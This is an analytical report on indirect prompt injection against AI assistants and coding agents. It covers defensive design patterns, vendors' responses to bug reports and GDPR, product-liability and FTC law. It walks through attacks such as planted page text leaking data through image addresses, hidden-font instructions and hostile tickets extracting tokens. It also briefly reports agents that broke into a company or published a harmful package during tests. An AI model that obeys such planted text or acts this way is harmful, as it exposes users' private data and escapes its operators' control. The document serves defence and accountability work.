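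Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, such as a tool that screens job applicants, but run no benchmark. They argue that the patterns prevent an attacker from doing certain things, but don't measure how much less useful the patterns make an application.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule they can apply without redesigning the model's work. In one session, an agent may do at most two of the following: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise.

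Under Meta's rule, an email assistant has three options. It can read only mail from trusted senders, it can run without access to real data, or it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. For example, it could research the web with no private data in its context, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It must not regain that ability during the session, because the untrusted web text stays in its context. Meta says the rule does not prevent false answers and fails if the supervising user approves a warning without reading it.

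### Ten web pages and one contract

Suppose the manager's notebook holds ten suppliers' web pages and one confidential contract. She asks which suppliers offer better delivery terms than the contract. One page contains planted text, and the model follows it. In an ordinary notebook the model reads all 11 documents together, so it could leak the contract price through an image address or tell her that the hostile supplier has the best terms.

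Her simplest protection is to use two notebooks, one for the web pages and one for the contract. This keeps the planted text out of the contract's context, whatever the model does. To compare the terms, though, she has to copy something across by hand. If she pastes a summary of the web pages into the contract notebook, the planted text may come with it. If she types the contract's delivery time into the web notebook, the planted text can expose that figure but not the price. It can still make the model misreport the other nine suppliers' terms, because the model reads all ten pages together.

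The provider could instead keep one notebook and show answers as plain text, with no images and no links to outside sites. This would have stopped the NotebookLM image attack. The notebook could keep its citations, because ordinary software can build links to the user's own documents without using an address the model wrote. But Gemini Notebook can also run code and search the web, so the provider would also have to prevent code and search requests from carrying contract data. A hostile page could still distort any part of the answer, including what it says about the contract, or persuade the user to paste text into a website.

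The strongest protection combines map-reduce with labels. A separate quarantined model reads each web page and fills in a form with the delivery time in days, the number of days allowed for reporting damage, and whether the supplier pays for late delivery. Software accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 365 for the first two and yes or no for the third. Each page can therefore produce one of 365 × 365 × 2 = 266,450 forms, none of which can contain an instruction. Another model then reads the contract and the ten forms, but no web text, and writes the comparison.

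The hostile page can now misstate only its own supplier's terms, which the supplier could do anyway by publishing false ones. It cannot affect the other nine forms or reach the contract. The manager does not see details that do not fit the form, such as a clause that allows slower deliveries in winter. If she asks an open question, such as whether any page contains unusual conditions, the quarantined models have to answer in free text. The software can show her that text but must keep it from the model that reads the contract. The text is still labeled untrusted, so the software would also refuse to open any web address in it.

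| Design | What it stops | What a hostile page can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate notebooks | Contact between web text and the contract | Misreport all ten suppliers' terms | Comparisons in one question |
| Plain-text answers | Requests from images and links | Misreport anything, or ask her to copy data out | Images and links to websites |
| One reader per page, with labels | Leaks and interference between pages | Misreport its own terms | Details that do not fit the form |

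Every design can still produce a false summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email whose planted text makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could stop the agent from sending any summary based on untrusted text, but that would also block accurate ones. For important decisions, the manager has to open the cited passage and read the supplier's terms herself.

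### Limiting tools and authorising each use

Many developers protect an agent by limiting its tools. An agent with no tool for deleting accounts cannot delete one, but if it has a refund tool, limiting its other tools does not restrict who can receive a refund or how much. Mellafe Zuvic examined the published code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular tool call is allowed, given the values the model supplied.

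In the demonstration, a simulated agent deceived by hostile text called a tool that changes the bank account to which a merchant's income goes. LangChain ran the call because the tool existed and the request was well formed. No real payment system was involved. The same request failed when it passed through ScopeGate, a separate program that checks five things in order:

1. The operator has listed the tool.
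2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money is below a ceiling.
4. The request has a key that prevents accidental repetition, where the operator requires one.
5. Every earlier check has passed, and otherwise ScopeGate refuses.

The approved list has to be stored where the model cannot change it. If the model could add accounts, planted text could get the attacker's account approved and then request the payment.

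ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", so such checks need testing too. These results come from one author's simulated payments and a small set of attacks. The finding about the toolkits is firmer because anyone can inspect the same versions of the code, though a developer can add the missing check.

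The check matters more with cheaper models, which a company running an agent for thousands of customers has a reason to choose. Across 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the low-cost ones attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

Permission to open pages controls which tools a web assistant can use, while a URL provenance rule controls whether it can open each address, based on where the address came from. A list of approved values works well for account numbers but less well for free text, since an email to an approved recipient can still contain the wrong attachment. FIDES's reader labels help with this because the software checks whether the recipient may read every source used in the message.

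### Approval prompts

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, most of these designs ask the user. CaMeL can ask when a recipient's address came from untrusted text. Chrome's agent asks before it visits a banking or medical site, before it signs in with a saved password, and before purchases or messages. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's check on outgoing addresses can show the user what it would send and ask her to confirm.

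Willison predicted in 2023 that asking users to approve an assistant's actions would fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. People use an assistant to avoid tedious work, and constant approval requests are tedious too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and DeepMind's researchers list user fatigue among CaMeL's limits. In 2025, Willison gave the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. These arguments rest on experience rather than measured approval rates.

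Kao and colleagues' README test is more direct evidence. Its readers were not expecting an attack, and none of them noticed the planted instructions. Hostile requests are harder still to spot when they are rare. If an agent sends the user ten requests a day and one a year is hostile, the user has to spot one among 3,650.

Approval prompts should be more useful when there are fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals an agent needs to complete its tasks. Adding label checks to an otherwise ordinary agent cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing completed tasks, because the agent asked only when an action broke a rule. Their own design, Prudentia, gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. These counts assume that the user approves every request in a harmless task,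 so they measure the burden on users, not how well users catch attacks.

Prudentia also lets the user approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, she can vouch for the email once and the agent will carry out all ten. But that one approval also covers any instruction she overlooked. Approving data this way suits a short message she has read in full. A supplier's page may contain text her browser never displays, so the software would at least have to show her exactly the text the model will receive.

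A prompt's timing and wording also affect how much protection it gives. Notion's prompt appeared after the data had left. In SecureClaw, an approval covers one exact request, so if the model changes the recipient afterwards, the software refuses to send. The prompt also needs to show the data and its destination in words written by the software, not the model. The manager can easily judge a request to send "lowest acceptable price: €41.50" to a supplier's site. She has much less to go on if the prompt requests permission only to open a page, and nothing if the planted text makes the assistant signal the price by choosing between two ordinary-looking addresses.

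## How vendors, users and researchers divide the responsibility

When a provider asks a user to approve an action, it gives the user part of the responsibility for the result. Providers also assign responsibility through their warnings and their rules for which security reports they accept. They have to be most explicit when a researcher shows them a web page that makes their assistant leak data, because they must then decide whether the product is at fault. The attacker is always to blame but is usually anonymous and out of reach, so the practical dispute is over who else should have prevented the leak.

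### How providers answer researchers

Many AI companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and publish rules on which flaws qualify. Researchers who reported hostile pages and messages have received five kinds of answer.

| Answer | Findings that received it |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Google on images in NotebookLM; Microsoft on a page with a deceptive font; Anthropic on the coffee-shop page, which it said it already knew about |
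| Known issue | Google on data theft through Antigravity's browser agent; Cursor on hostile support tickets |
| Intended behaviour | Google on images in Antigravity; Anthropic on an attack on Claude Code |
| Out of scope | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser on the deceptive font; Google on the same font, after first accepting the report |
| The user's choice | Cursor on the tickets; Perplexity on the deceptive font |

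Google had not fixed the image leak in NotebookLM 132 days after Rehberger reported it, so he published the flaw, following the custom of giving companies three or four months. Google then fixed it within five days. Embrace The Red does not explain the delay, but if the repair took less than a week, the flaw was probably a low priority rather than hard to fix.

In November 2025, a year and a half after repairing an image leak in another product, Google responded differently to a very similar leak in its code editor, Antigravity. Another researcher had found that planted text could make Antigravity leak data through images, and wrote that Google had marked the report as intended behaviour. Willison noted the same month that Google's page for bug hunters also listed reports of data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as ineligible for rewards, because that was a known issue.

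Anthropic fixed the flaw that allowed Ayush Paul's coffee-shop attack on Claude's memory but paid no reward. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes another attack on Claude's memory, which Rehberger reported in March 2026. Anthropic closed that report as a safety issue and suggested sending it to a different address, but Rehberger never heard back from there.

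The coding agent Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier, not the user, approves most of its actions. In August 2026 Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and in 10 of 15 runs the agent ran a program that came from the site. Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier".

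Zenity Labs used support tickets to get Cursor's coding assistant to send out an access token. Cursor called this a known issue and said it always advises users to review each connector before installing it and to choose only those that handle trusted content.

The best comparison between companies comes from LayerX, which reported its deceptive-font page to seven of them within three days in December 2025. Microsoft opened a case the next day, asked for the full 90 days before publication, and fixed the problem. Google rated the report high priority, then closed it six weeks later because it could not identify a scenario with "significant user harm". Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Dia's maker each closed their reports within two days. Anthropic cited rules that exclude social engineering and problems with the content of a model's answers. LayerX chose which sentences to quote, but they are long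 enough to show each company's reasoning. When the finding became public in March 2026, Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) called the responses disappointing.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Under Dia's rules, a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it automatically sends out a user's sensitive data or takes unauthorised actions as the user. Most of these answers follow the same test. The NotebookLM images and the coffee-shop links meet it because the data left without any decision by the user, but the font page does not because the user has to type the dangerous commands herself. Google used similar reasoning when it called LayerX's scenario "overly reliant on social engineering".

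The test doesn't explain the companies' answers about coding agents. Antigravity sent out credentials and Claude Code ran an attacker's program, both without the user's approval. In these cases, the company's answer seems to have depended on whether it had ever promised to prevent the harm. Google warns people about data theft when they first open Antigravity, and Anthropic maintains that Claude Code's auto mode was never a guarantee. By contrast, Google announced firm limits for its agent in Chrome, and it pays researchers who breach them.

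A provider can reduce the number of its official vulnerabilities by publishing a warning. That would be fair if users could follow the warnings, but some are hard to follow while using the product as intended. For example, a purchasing manager might ask an assistant to compare a supplier's web page with her contracts. This is a normal use of the product, but it mixes untrusted pages with sensitive data, which Anthropic advises developers who use its page-fetching tool to avoid. OpenAI reminds users that website content is untrusted, but that doesn't give her a way to make the comparison safely.

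Microsoft seems more willing than the other vendors to accept responsibility for a flaw. It fixed the font problem and treated EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, as severe. But two reports are too few to show that this is its policy, and the font problem was minor for Microsoft's engineers if the fix was simple.

What companies say when they promote a feature can also weaken warnings about it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, a few weeks earlier, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The company had also commissioned the test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. Rehberger published the attack on 26 August.

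The zero is compatible with Rehberger's successful attack because the tests did not include Rehberger's method. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley considers Anthropic's reply honest and more useful than a promise that no classifier could keep, but says Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Rehberger thinks the zero and the reply are inconsistent. Anthropic had given some notice of the limits in its engineering post on auto mode, which describes one safeguard as "best-effort" and concedes that lists of this kind are never complete. But most users would have seen the new default and the reassuring zero first, and the clearest statement of the limits came in a reply to a researcher.

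### What the user chooses

Providers who hold the user responsible argue that she chose the page, received their warning, and could have declined. Perplexity made this argument about LayerX's page, comparing the situation to "reading bad advice on any website and choosing to follow it".

That comparison leaves out the assistant. In LayerX's scenario, a wary user asks for the assistant's opinion, and in many cases it encourages her to follow the instructions. Perplexity is right that nobody broke into its servers or got past a login, but its product still falsely reassured a careful user. LayerX suggests that an assistant that cannot compare a page's displayed text with its code should stop calling pages safe. This would be easy for a provider to do, whatever it decides about its bounty rules.

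The argument assumes that the user can judge a page before she adds it. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that human visitors to Paul's coffee-shop site saw nothing hostile. Even a familiar address can mislead. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a flaw in Anthropic's website, claude.com, that let an attacker write a claude.com link that forwarded visitors to any other address. Google checks only the host name in an advertisement's link, so an attacker could buy a search advertisement that displayed claude.com and led to a link containing planted instructions. A user who checked the address would have been more confident about clicking on the advertisement.

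A user may also correctly judge a source to be safe, only for it to change later. Cursor advises users to review a connector before installing it. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), someone published fifteen clean versions of a connector called postmark-mcp, then added a single line that sent data out. A user who followed Cursor's advice and installed a clean version would have found nothing wrong. Shared Drive files in a notebook can also change after a user has checked them.

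When the assistant searches for pages itself, the user chooses only the question. The user in Paul's demonstration, for example, did not pick the attacker's site. Someone who imports 300 pages from a research tool has chosen to accept text from strangers but has not judged any particular page.

Antigravity warns users of the risk, but its recommended settings let Gemini decide when to ask for a review, and the editor can run several agents in the background at once. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that people who use Antigravity this way will check every action and keep sensitive data away from the agents. The objection is strong because the company that wrote the warning also designed the features that make it hard to follow.

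Claude Code's users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to an Anthropic engineering post that Byteflare hosts in Japanese translation. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a user who read every one might approve just as many. But Anthropic also writes that users grow tired of the prompts and stop looking closely at what they approve. It offers auto mode as a remedy, so it can hardly expect users' attention to make up for what auto mode's classifier misses.

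Users have a larger share of the responsibility for their own material, because they know which documents are sensitive and the provider often doesn't. Rehberger advised NotebookLM's users not to process sensitive information or data from untrusted sources, which would rule out many of the things people want a notebook for. It is more realistic to expect a manager to leave her contracts out of a chat that doesn't need them. Willison similarly advises programmers that any cloud credentials an agent can read should belong to a test account with a strict spending limit, so that a thief gains little.

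### What the provider controls

The argument for holding vendors responsible is that they control the channels through which data can leave the assistant, can see attacks on many users, and can fix a flaw once for everyone.

When an assistant runs on the provider's servers, the provider controls nearly every way data can leave. Google can change which images Gemini Notebook displays and which addresses its servers request, but the manager cannot. When the software runs on the user's own computer, the provider shares control with the user or her employer. Rehberger's attack relied on a program that fetched more code from the attacker's server, and Crosley argues that a container with restricted network access would have contained it. The user or her employer decides whether to run the agent in such a container. The provider chooses the default settings that most people never change, such as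 Antigravity's list of approved sites.

Providers also receive evidence that users and researchers lack. If a site sends its hostile text only to an assistant, only the attacker and the provider ever handle that text. Anthropic said it already knew of the gap that Paul reported, and OpenAI said the same of the name-lookup gap that Check Point reported, so providers evidently look for such flaws. But both gaps were still open when outsiders found them.

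A provider that has the evidence may also fail to recognise an attack. The site in Rehberger's attack offered an archive of files and contained no instruction that the model obeyed. Claude Code sensibly refused to run a program it found in the archive and wrote its own, which loaded a hostile file from the archive by mistake. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's correction that this is a "confused environment attack" rather than an ordinary prompt injection. A provider searching its records for planted instructions would have found none. In a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The user had no part in that decision, and the provider's own safeguard made the damage worse.

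A single fix protects everyone, but everyone also has to live with its drawbacks. After Paul's report, the assistant in the Claude app could no longer follow links for its users, which seems a reasonable sacrifice to keep the contents of its memory from strangers. LayerX's main proposal, to display every page with its fonts and compare the result with the code, would be more burdensome, because an assistant that opens hundreds of pages for one report would have to do this hundreds of times.

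Perplexity told LayerX that the weakness LayerX had found was a known limitation of language models, not a bug in Perplexity's security controls. The limitation is indeed known, but OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, draws a different conclusion from it. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders tell developers to expect the model to be fooled and to build the system around it so that "nothing important breaks". If the weakness is well known and permanent, a provider has more reason to block the routes by which data can leave, because it cannot claim to have been surprised.

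Anthropic has acted partly on this view, although it closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. Six days after Rehberger published, a new version of Claude Code stopped automatically approving three kinds of action, including attempts to evade network restrictions, unless the user's settings marked them as expected. It also began asking once before reading files outside the project's folders. Crosley notes that Anthropic did not claim either change would have stopped the attack, and its release notes do not link them to Rehberger's work.

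On this evidence, the provider bears most of the responsibility for data that leaks automatically and for the default settings. It bears less when the user has to act outside the product, as on LayerX's page, but it is still responsible for what the assistant told them.

### Employers and site owners

At work, the user often hasn't chosen the features that make an attack possible. Cursor's advice to use only trusted content was little help to the developer in Zenity's attack, because someone else had decided to let customers' emails into the ticket system. The employer could have followed the advice by keeping customer tickets away from an assistant that could read the company's code, or by removing the assistant's internet access.

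Employers can also take precautions that individual employees usually can't. They can decide who may use a product and which connectors stay on, and they can require coding agents to run in isolation, which Anthropic describes as the real security boundary for Claude Code. An employer that connects an assistant to company mail and takes none of these precautions has made that choice for its employees, so it would be unfair to blame an employee whose ordinary question later leads to a leak.

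Employers depend on what providers tell them. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the change covered its Team plan as well as individual subscriptions, so a small firm's developers could be using auto mode without anyone at the firm having assessed it. Salesforce alone was responsible for its list of trusted domains, and its customers could not reasonably be expected to know that the list still included a domain Salesforce had let expire.

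Website owners bear less of the responsibility. The owner of a hacked site or a forum did not plant the hostile text and may not know that AI assistants read its pages, but only the owner can delete the text for every later reader. Brave's researchers warned that summarising a single Reddit post could expose a signed-in user's bank account or mail, and Reddit's moderators have no way to know what an assistant will do with a post. A forum could reasonably strip invisible text and unusual formatting from users' posts, because human readers lose nothing by it, but nobody could expect it to detect a persuasive lie about a company's approval procedure.

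In the attack that Oasis Security found, an advertisement used a forwarding page on claude.com, which Anthropic owns, to look trustworthy. Such pages are a well-known weakness, and a site owner can fix one by limiting the addresses it forwards to. Site owners are therefore more responsible for this kind of flaw than for text that strangers post on their sites.

### How flaws become public

Researchers have little power over providers apart from publication. The providers of NotebookLM and Notion made repairs only when the flaws were published. Researchers normally wait for a repair before publishing, because publishing earlier also informs attackers. This process worked as intended for the font problem, where Microsoft asked for 90 days and a private report was followed by a repair and then a public account.

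Researchers may publish an attack without first notifying the vendor if the vendor has already said it knows about the problem. PromptArmor gave Google no advance notice of its attack on Antigravity because Google had already acknowledged that such attacks were possible. Google knew in general that data might leak, but without the details it had no chance to remove the dangerous site from its default list before readers learned about it. It also got no advance warning of the three other leaks that PromptArmor had found.

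Refusing to pay for known problems is sensible in principle, since a company would otherwise pay repeatedly for the same flaw. But an outsider cannot check a company's claim that its own staff found a flaw first, so Paul had to take Anthropic's word for it. A provider could remove the doubt by publishing a dated list of the flaws it is working on, at least in general terms. Google's page on Antigravity partly does this, but it describes a whole class of attack and so excludes new methods as well as old ones.

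Security teams usually learn about flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifying number. It is unclear how many of the flaws that hostile web pages exploit receive one. OWASP's reviews of AI incidents in 2026 can't show the rate, because OWASP selects the cases. OWASP (2026) says its first review, which ran from 1 January to 11 April, is not exhaustive. The second covers six cases. The third, for July to September, gives CVE numbers "where available", which implies that some of its cases have none.

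The third review also gives a sense of which incidents attract attention. None of its main cases began with a user adding a web page. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* lists them as a break-in by OpenAI's test agents at the AI company Hugging Face, malware that spread through software packages, and a Claude agent that published a harmful package during a test.

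For its 2026 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, OWASP gave 75% of the weight to a vote by practitioners and 25% to 6,639 incidents from public databases. Prompt injection came first because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says companies work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database.

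The answers researchers received suggest another reason for the low count. A report that a company closes as out of scope or as intended behaviour may never get a database entry, even when the attack works. Both explanations are probably partly true, but it is impossible to tell from the count which has the larger effect. The difference matters to users, because OWASP's explanation means that the defences are working, while the other means that companies' definitions keep working attacks out of the statistics.

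The public record of flaws is fuller for software that people install themselves than for hosted assistants. In OWASP's June 2026 survey of 53 agent projects, the workflow tool n8n had 57 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) and Claude Code had 22. Cursor has a CVE number for a flaw that let attackers misuse commands its users had already approved. Developers need such notices because they have to install the repaired version. A provider can repair a hosted assistant overnight without its users doing anything, so it is under less pressure to announce the flaw. EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted assistant, still has an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

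Users of hosted assistants would still benefit from a public vulnerability entry. An employee who kept contracts in the same NotebookLM notebook as a stranger's customer list in early 2024 might have lost data before Google fixed the flaw. If an entry gave the dates and explained how the data leaked, her employer could search its network records from that period for image requests from her browser to unfamiliar sites.

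## What the law says about a leak caused by a malicious page

A provider's decision to close a researcher's report as out of scope does not bind a court. What the provider owes a victim depends on where they live, what leaked, and whether they were using the assistant for themselves or for an employer. For example, a woman in France might connect her email to an assistant on her personal account, then add a campsite's web page to plan a holiday. Text planted in the page causes the assistant to write the date of her hospital appointment and her doctor's name into an image address. When her browser requests the image, the attacker's server records both details.

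### A private user's mail under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. On a personal account the provider is the controller, and providers generally accept that role in their European privacy policies. The woman is not a controller, because the GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. The exemption does not cover the provider. The attacker also has duties under the GDPR, but the woman will probably never learn who the attacker is.

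Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and how the company uses the data. A provider therefore doesn't have to prevent every leak. The leading case on what it must show is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), which arose from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, after which personal data about millions of people appeared on the internet.

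The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate. But when a victim claims compensation, the controller has to prove that its security was adequate. National judges must examine the security measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had. Even when criminals stole the data, the controller escapes liability only if it shows that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the harm.

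The burden of proof matters a great deal to the woman in the example. She has no access to the provider's filters, test results or server logs, and without them she could hardly show what the provider did wrong.

The ruling concerned an ordinary intrusion, so what follows is an inference about how judges would apply it to planted text. A provider that still displayed images from any address would probably struggle to defend itself, because researchers had publicised that leak by 2024 and a content security policy is an inexpensive, well-known fix. The provider would have a better case if it had restricted which addresses the assistant could open and the attacker had got round the restriction by publishing hundreds of pages in advance. It could also cite its model's low failure rate in tests, though a judge who looked closely would see that such rates depend heavily on how the attack is worded.

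The woman's choice of the page seems a weak defence for the provider if it invited her to add any page she liked and she couldn't see the hostile text.

### Reporting the leak and paying for it

A controller normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. But the assistant's answer can look normal after an attack, so a leak like this one could go unreported because neither the controller nor the people affected notice it.

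The EU may soon relax the rule. Under the proposal that Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes, controllers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed both changes on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies in December 2026. The hospital appointment would probably need reporting under either version, but many leaks of less sensitive mail would no longer be reported to regulators.

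To win compensation under Article 82, the woman needs an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage need not be financial. In the Bulgarian case the court accepted that fear of future misuse can be enough, and it had already ruled that damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. She would still have to show that she suffered the fear, and the judge would have to find it well founded. That should not be difficult with her medical details on an attacker's server, but it would be much harder for someone whose leaked data was only a campsite's opening hours.

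### When customers' data leaks from a company account

Now suppose the purchasing manager adds her supplier's page to an assistant on her company's account, and the assistant leaks the names, addresses and order histories of customers whose complaints are in her mailbox. The planted text and the technical flaw are the same as before, but the legal roles change.

| | Private user | Employee on a company account |
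|---|---|---|
| Controller | The provider | The employer |
| Processor | Any subcontractors of the provider | The provider |
| Who reports to the authority | The provider | The employer, once the provider has told it or it finds out itself |
| Who can claim compensation | The user, and other people whose details were in her mail | The customers |

The provider is a processor only while it follows the employer's instructions. If it started using the customers' data for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use. The manager herself is normally neither, because she handles the data under her employer's authority.

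The customers can sue the employer, which would have to prove that its security was adequate. The judge might ask why the assistant could read a mailbox full of complaints when the manager needed it for supplier terms. An employer that put customer files into Gemini Notebook would also have to explain why it chose a product that its data loss prevention filter doesn't cover. It couldn't just answer that the provider is well known, because the GDPR requires it to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

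Article 32 also applies directly to processors, so a customer could claim from the provider for failing to close an obvious route for data to leak. However, a processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the employer's lawful instructions. If both companies are responsible, the customer can recover the full amount from either one, and the company that pays can then claim a share from the other. Customers therefore don't have to work out whether a connector setting or the way the provider displays images was more to blame.

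The GDPR protects only personal data, so if the page extracted the lowest price the manager would accept, her employer would have to rely on its contract with the provider or use trade secret law against the attacker. The law firm Kilpatrick notes that no US court has settled whether prompt injection is a form of reverse engineering, which is a lawful way to learn a trade secret. The firm expects courts to treat prompt injection as improper.

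### Product liability

The EU has also rewritten the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December 2026 it does not yet cover any products. The original date was 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May 2026.

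Even after these rules start to apply, they may not cover every assistant. Coverage depends on when a company first makes the product available in the EU, and many assistants have been on sale there for years. A large enough change might make an old assistant count as a new product, but it is unclear how that works for a service that changes every few weeks.

For products it does cover, the directive leaves little room for the arguments that providers have made to researchers:

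- Software is a product even if the company runs it in the cloud or gives it away as part of its business.
- A warning does not make a defective product safe, and a security weakness can itself be the defect.
- An attacker's part in causing the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the injured person's own fault may.
- No contract term can exclude or limit the liability.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

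A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be hard to argue for planted instructions, which researchers have described publicly since 2023.

None of this would help the woman whose hospital appointment leaked, because a loss of privacy alone is not damage under the directive. The directive compensates for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. In its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union distinguishes data leaks from destroyed data and adds that a privacy infringement should not trigger liability by itself. She would have a claim if the planted text made the assistant delete her family photographs and she had no backup, or if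 the leak caused an illness that a doctor could certify.

The purchasing manager's employer couldn't claim in any of these cases, because the directive compensates only natural persons. So the EU's strictest liability rules cover an assistant that deletes a consumer's files. Anyone whose data leaks still depends on the GDPR, under which a provider can defend itself by proving that its security was adequate.

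### Security duties for the product itself

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets security requirements that apply before a leak occurs. It covers software and devices that connect to a network, along with cloud functions that the manufacturer designed for them and that they need in order to work. A desktop assistant, a code editor such as Antigravity or a browser extension therefore falls under the act. An assistant used only through a website probably does not, because the act leaves most stand-alone online services to other rules.

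As adopted in 2024, the act required manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its other duties, including secure design, start on 11 December 2027. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This is much broader than most bug bounty rules, so a company couldn't avoid reporting a flaw just by calling it intended behaviour. But the duty to report applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so PromptArmor's demonstration against Antigravity would not trigger it.

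The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing prompt injection. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, but not comparing suppliers' terms with a general assistant. A company that used the same assistant to rank CVs could be covered, and that use carries a real danger, since PromptArmor's attack on Notion began with a candidate's CV.

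Those duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The amendment also gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

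The AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. That duty mainly covers protecting the model and the computers it runs on from theft and tampering, so it is hard to read as a duty to keep a user's mail from leaking through an image address.

### Claims against a provider in the United States

If the same woman lived in the United States, she would look to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state law and her contract with the provider. The FTC can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive. Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy* sets out the FTC's test for deception: the company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead, the consumer must have been acting reasonably, and the matter must be important enough to affect her choice.

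In the United States, a provider that advertised its assistant as safe from hostile pages could fail the test for deception after a leak. A provider that published its failure rate and a clear warning would be much less likely to fail it, since a reasonable customer would then know the risk. Under the EU directive, however, a warning could not protect a provider from liability for a defective product.

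A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. The provider could argue that the woman was free not to add the page. She could answer that nobody can avoid text that the browser hides. Her argument seems the better one if the assistant found the page itself.

In 2003 the FTC settled with the clothing company Guess over a comparable failure, which had left customers' data open to SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent, so it would be hard to call a company careless merely because its model followed instructions on a page. Letting the model's output load images from any site is closer to what Guess did, because the fix is well known.

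It is unclear how the current FTC would treat such a case. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September 2026 that developers should answer for harm done by their agents, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He also said that the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could apply to AI developers. He reasoned that a tool does what someone tells it to do, but that doesn't settle who is liable for a leak caused by a malicious page, because the attacker gives the instruction.

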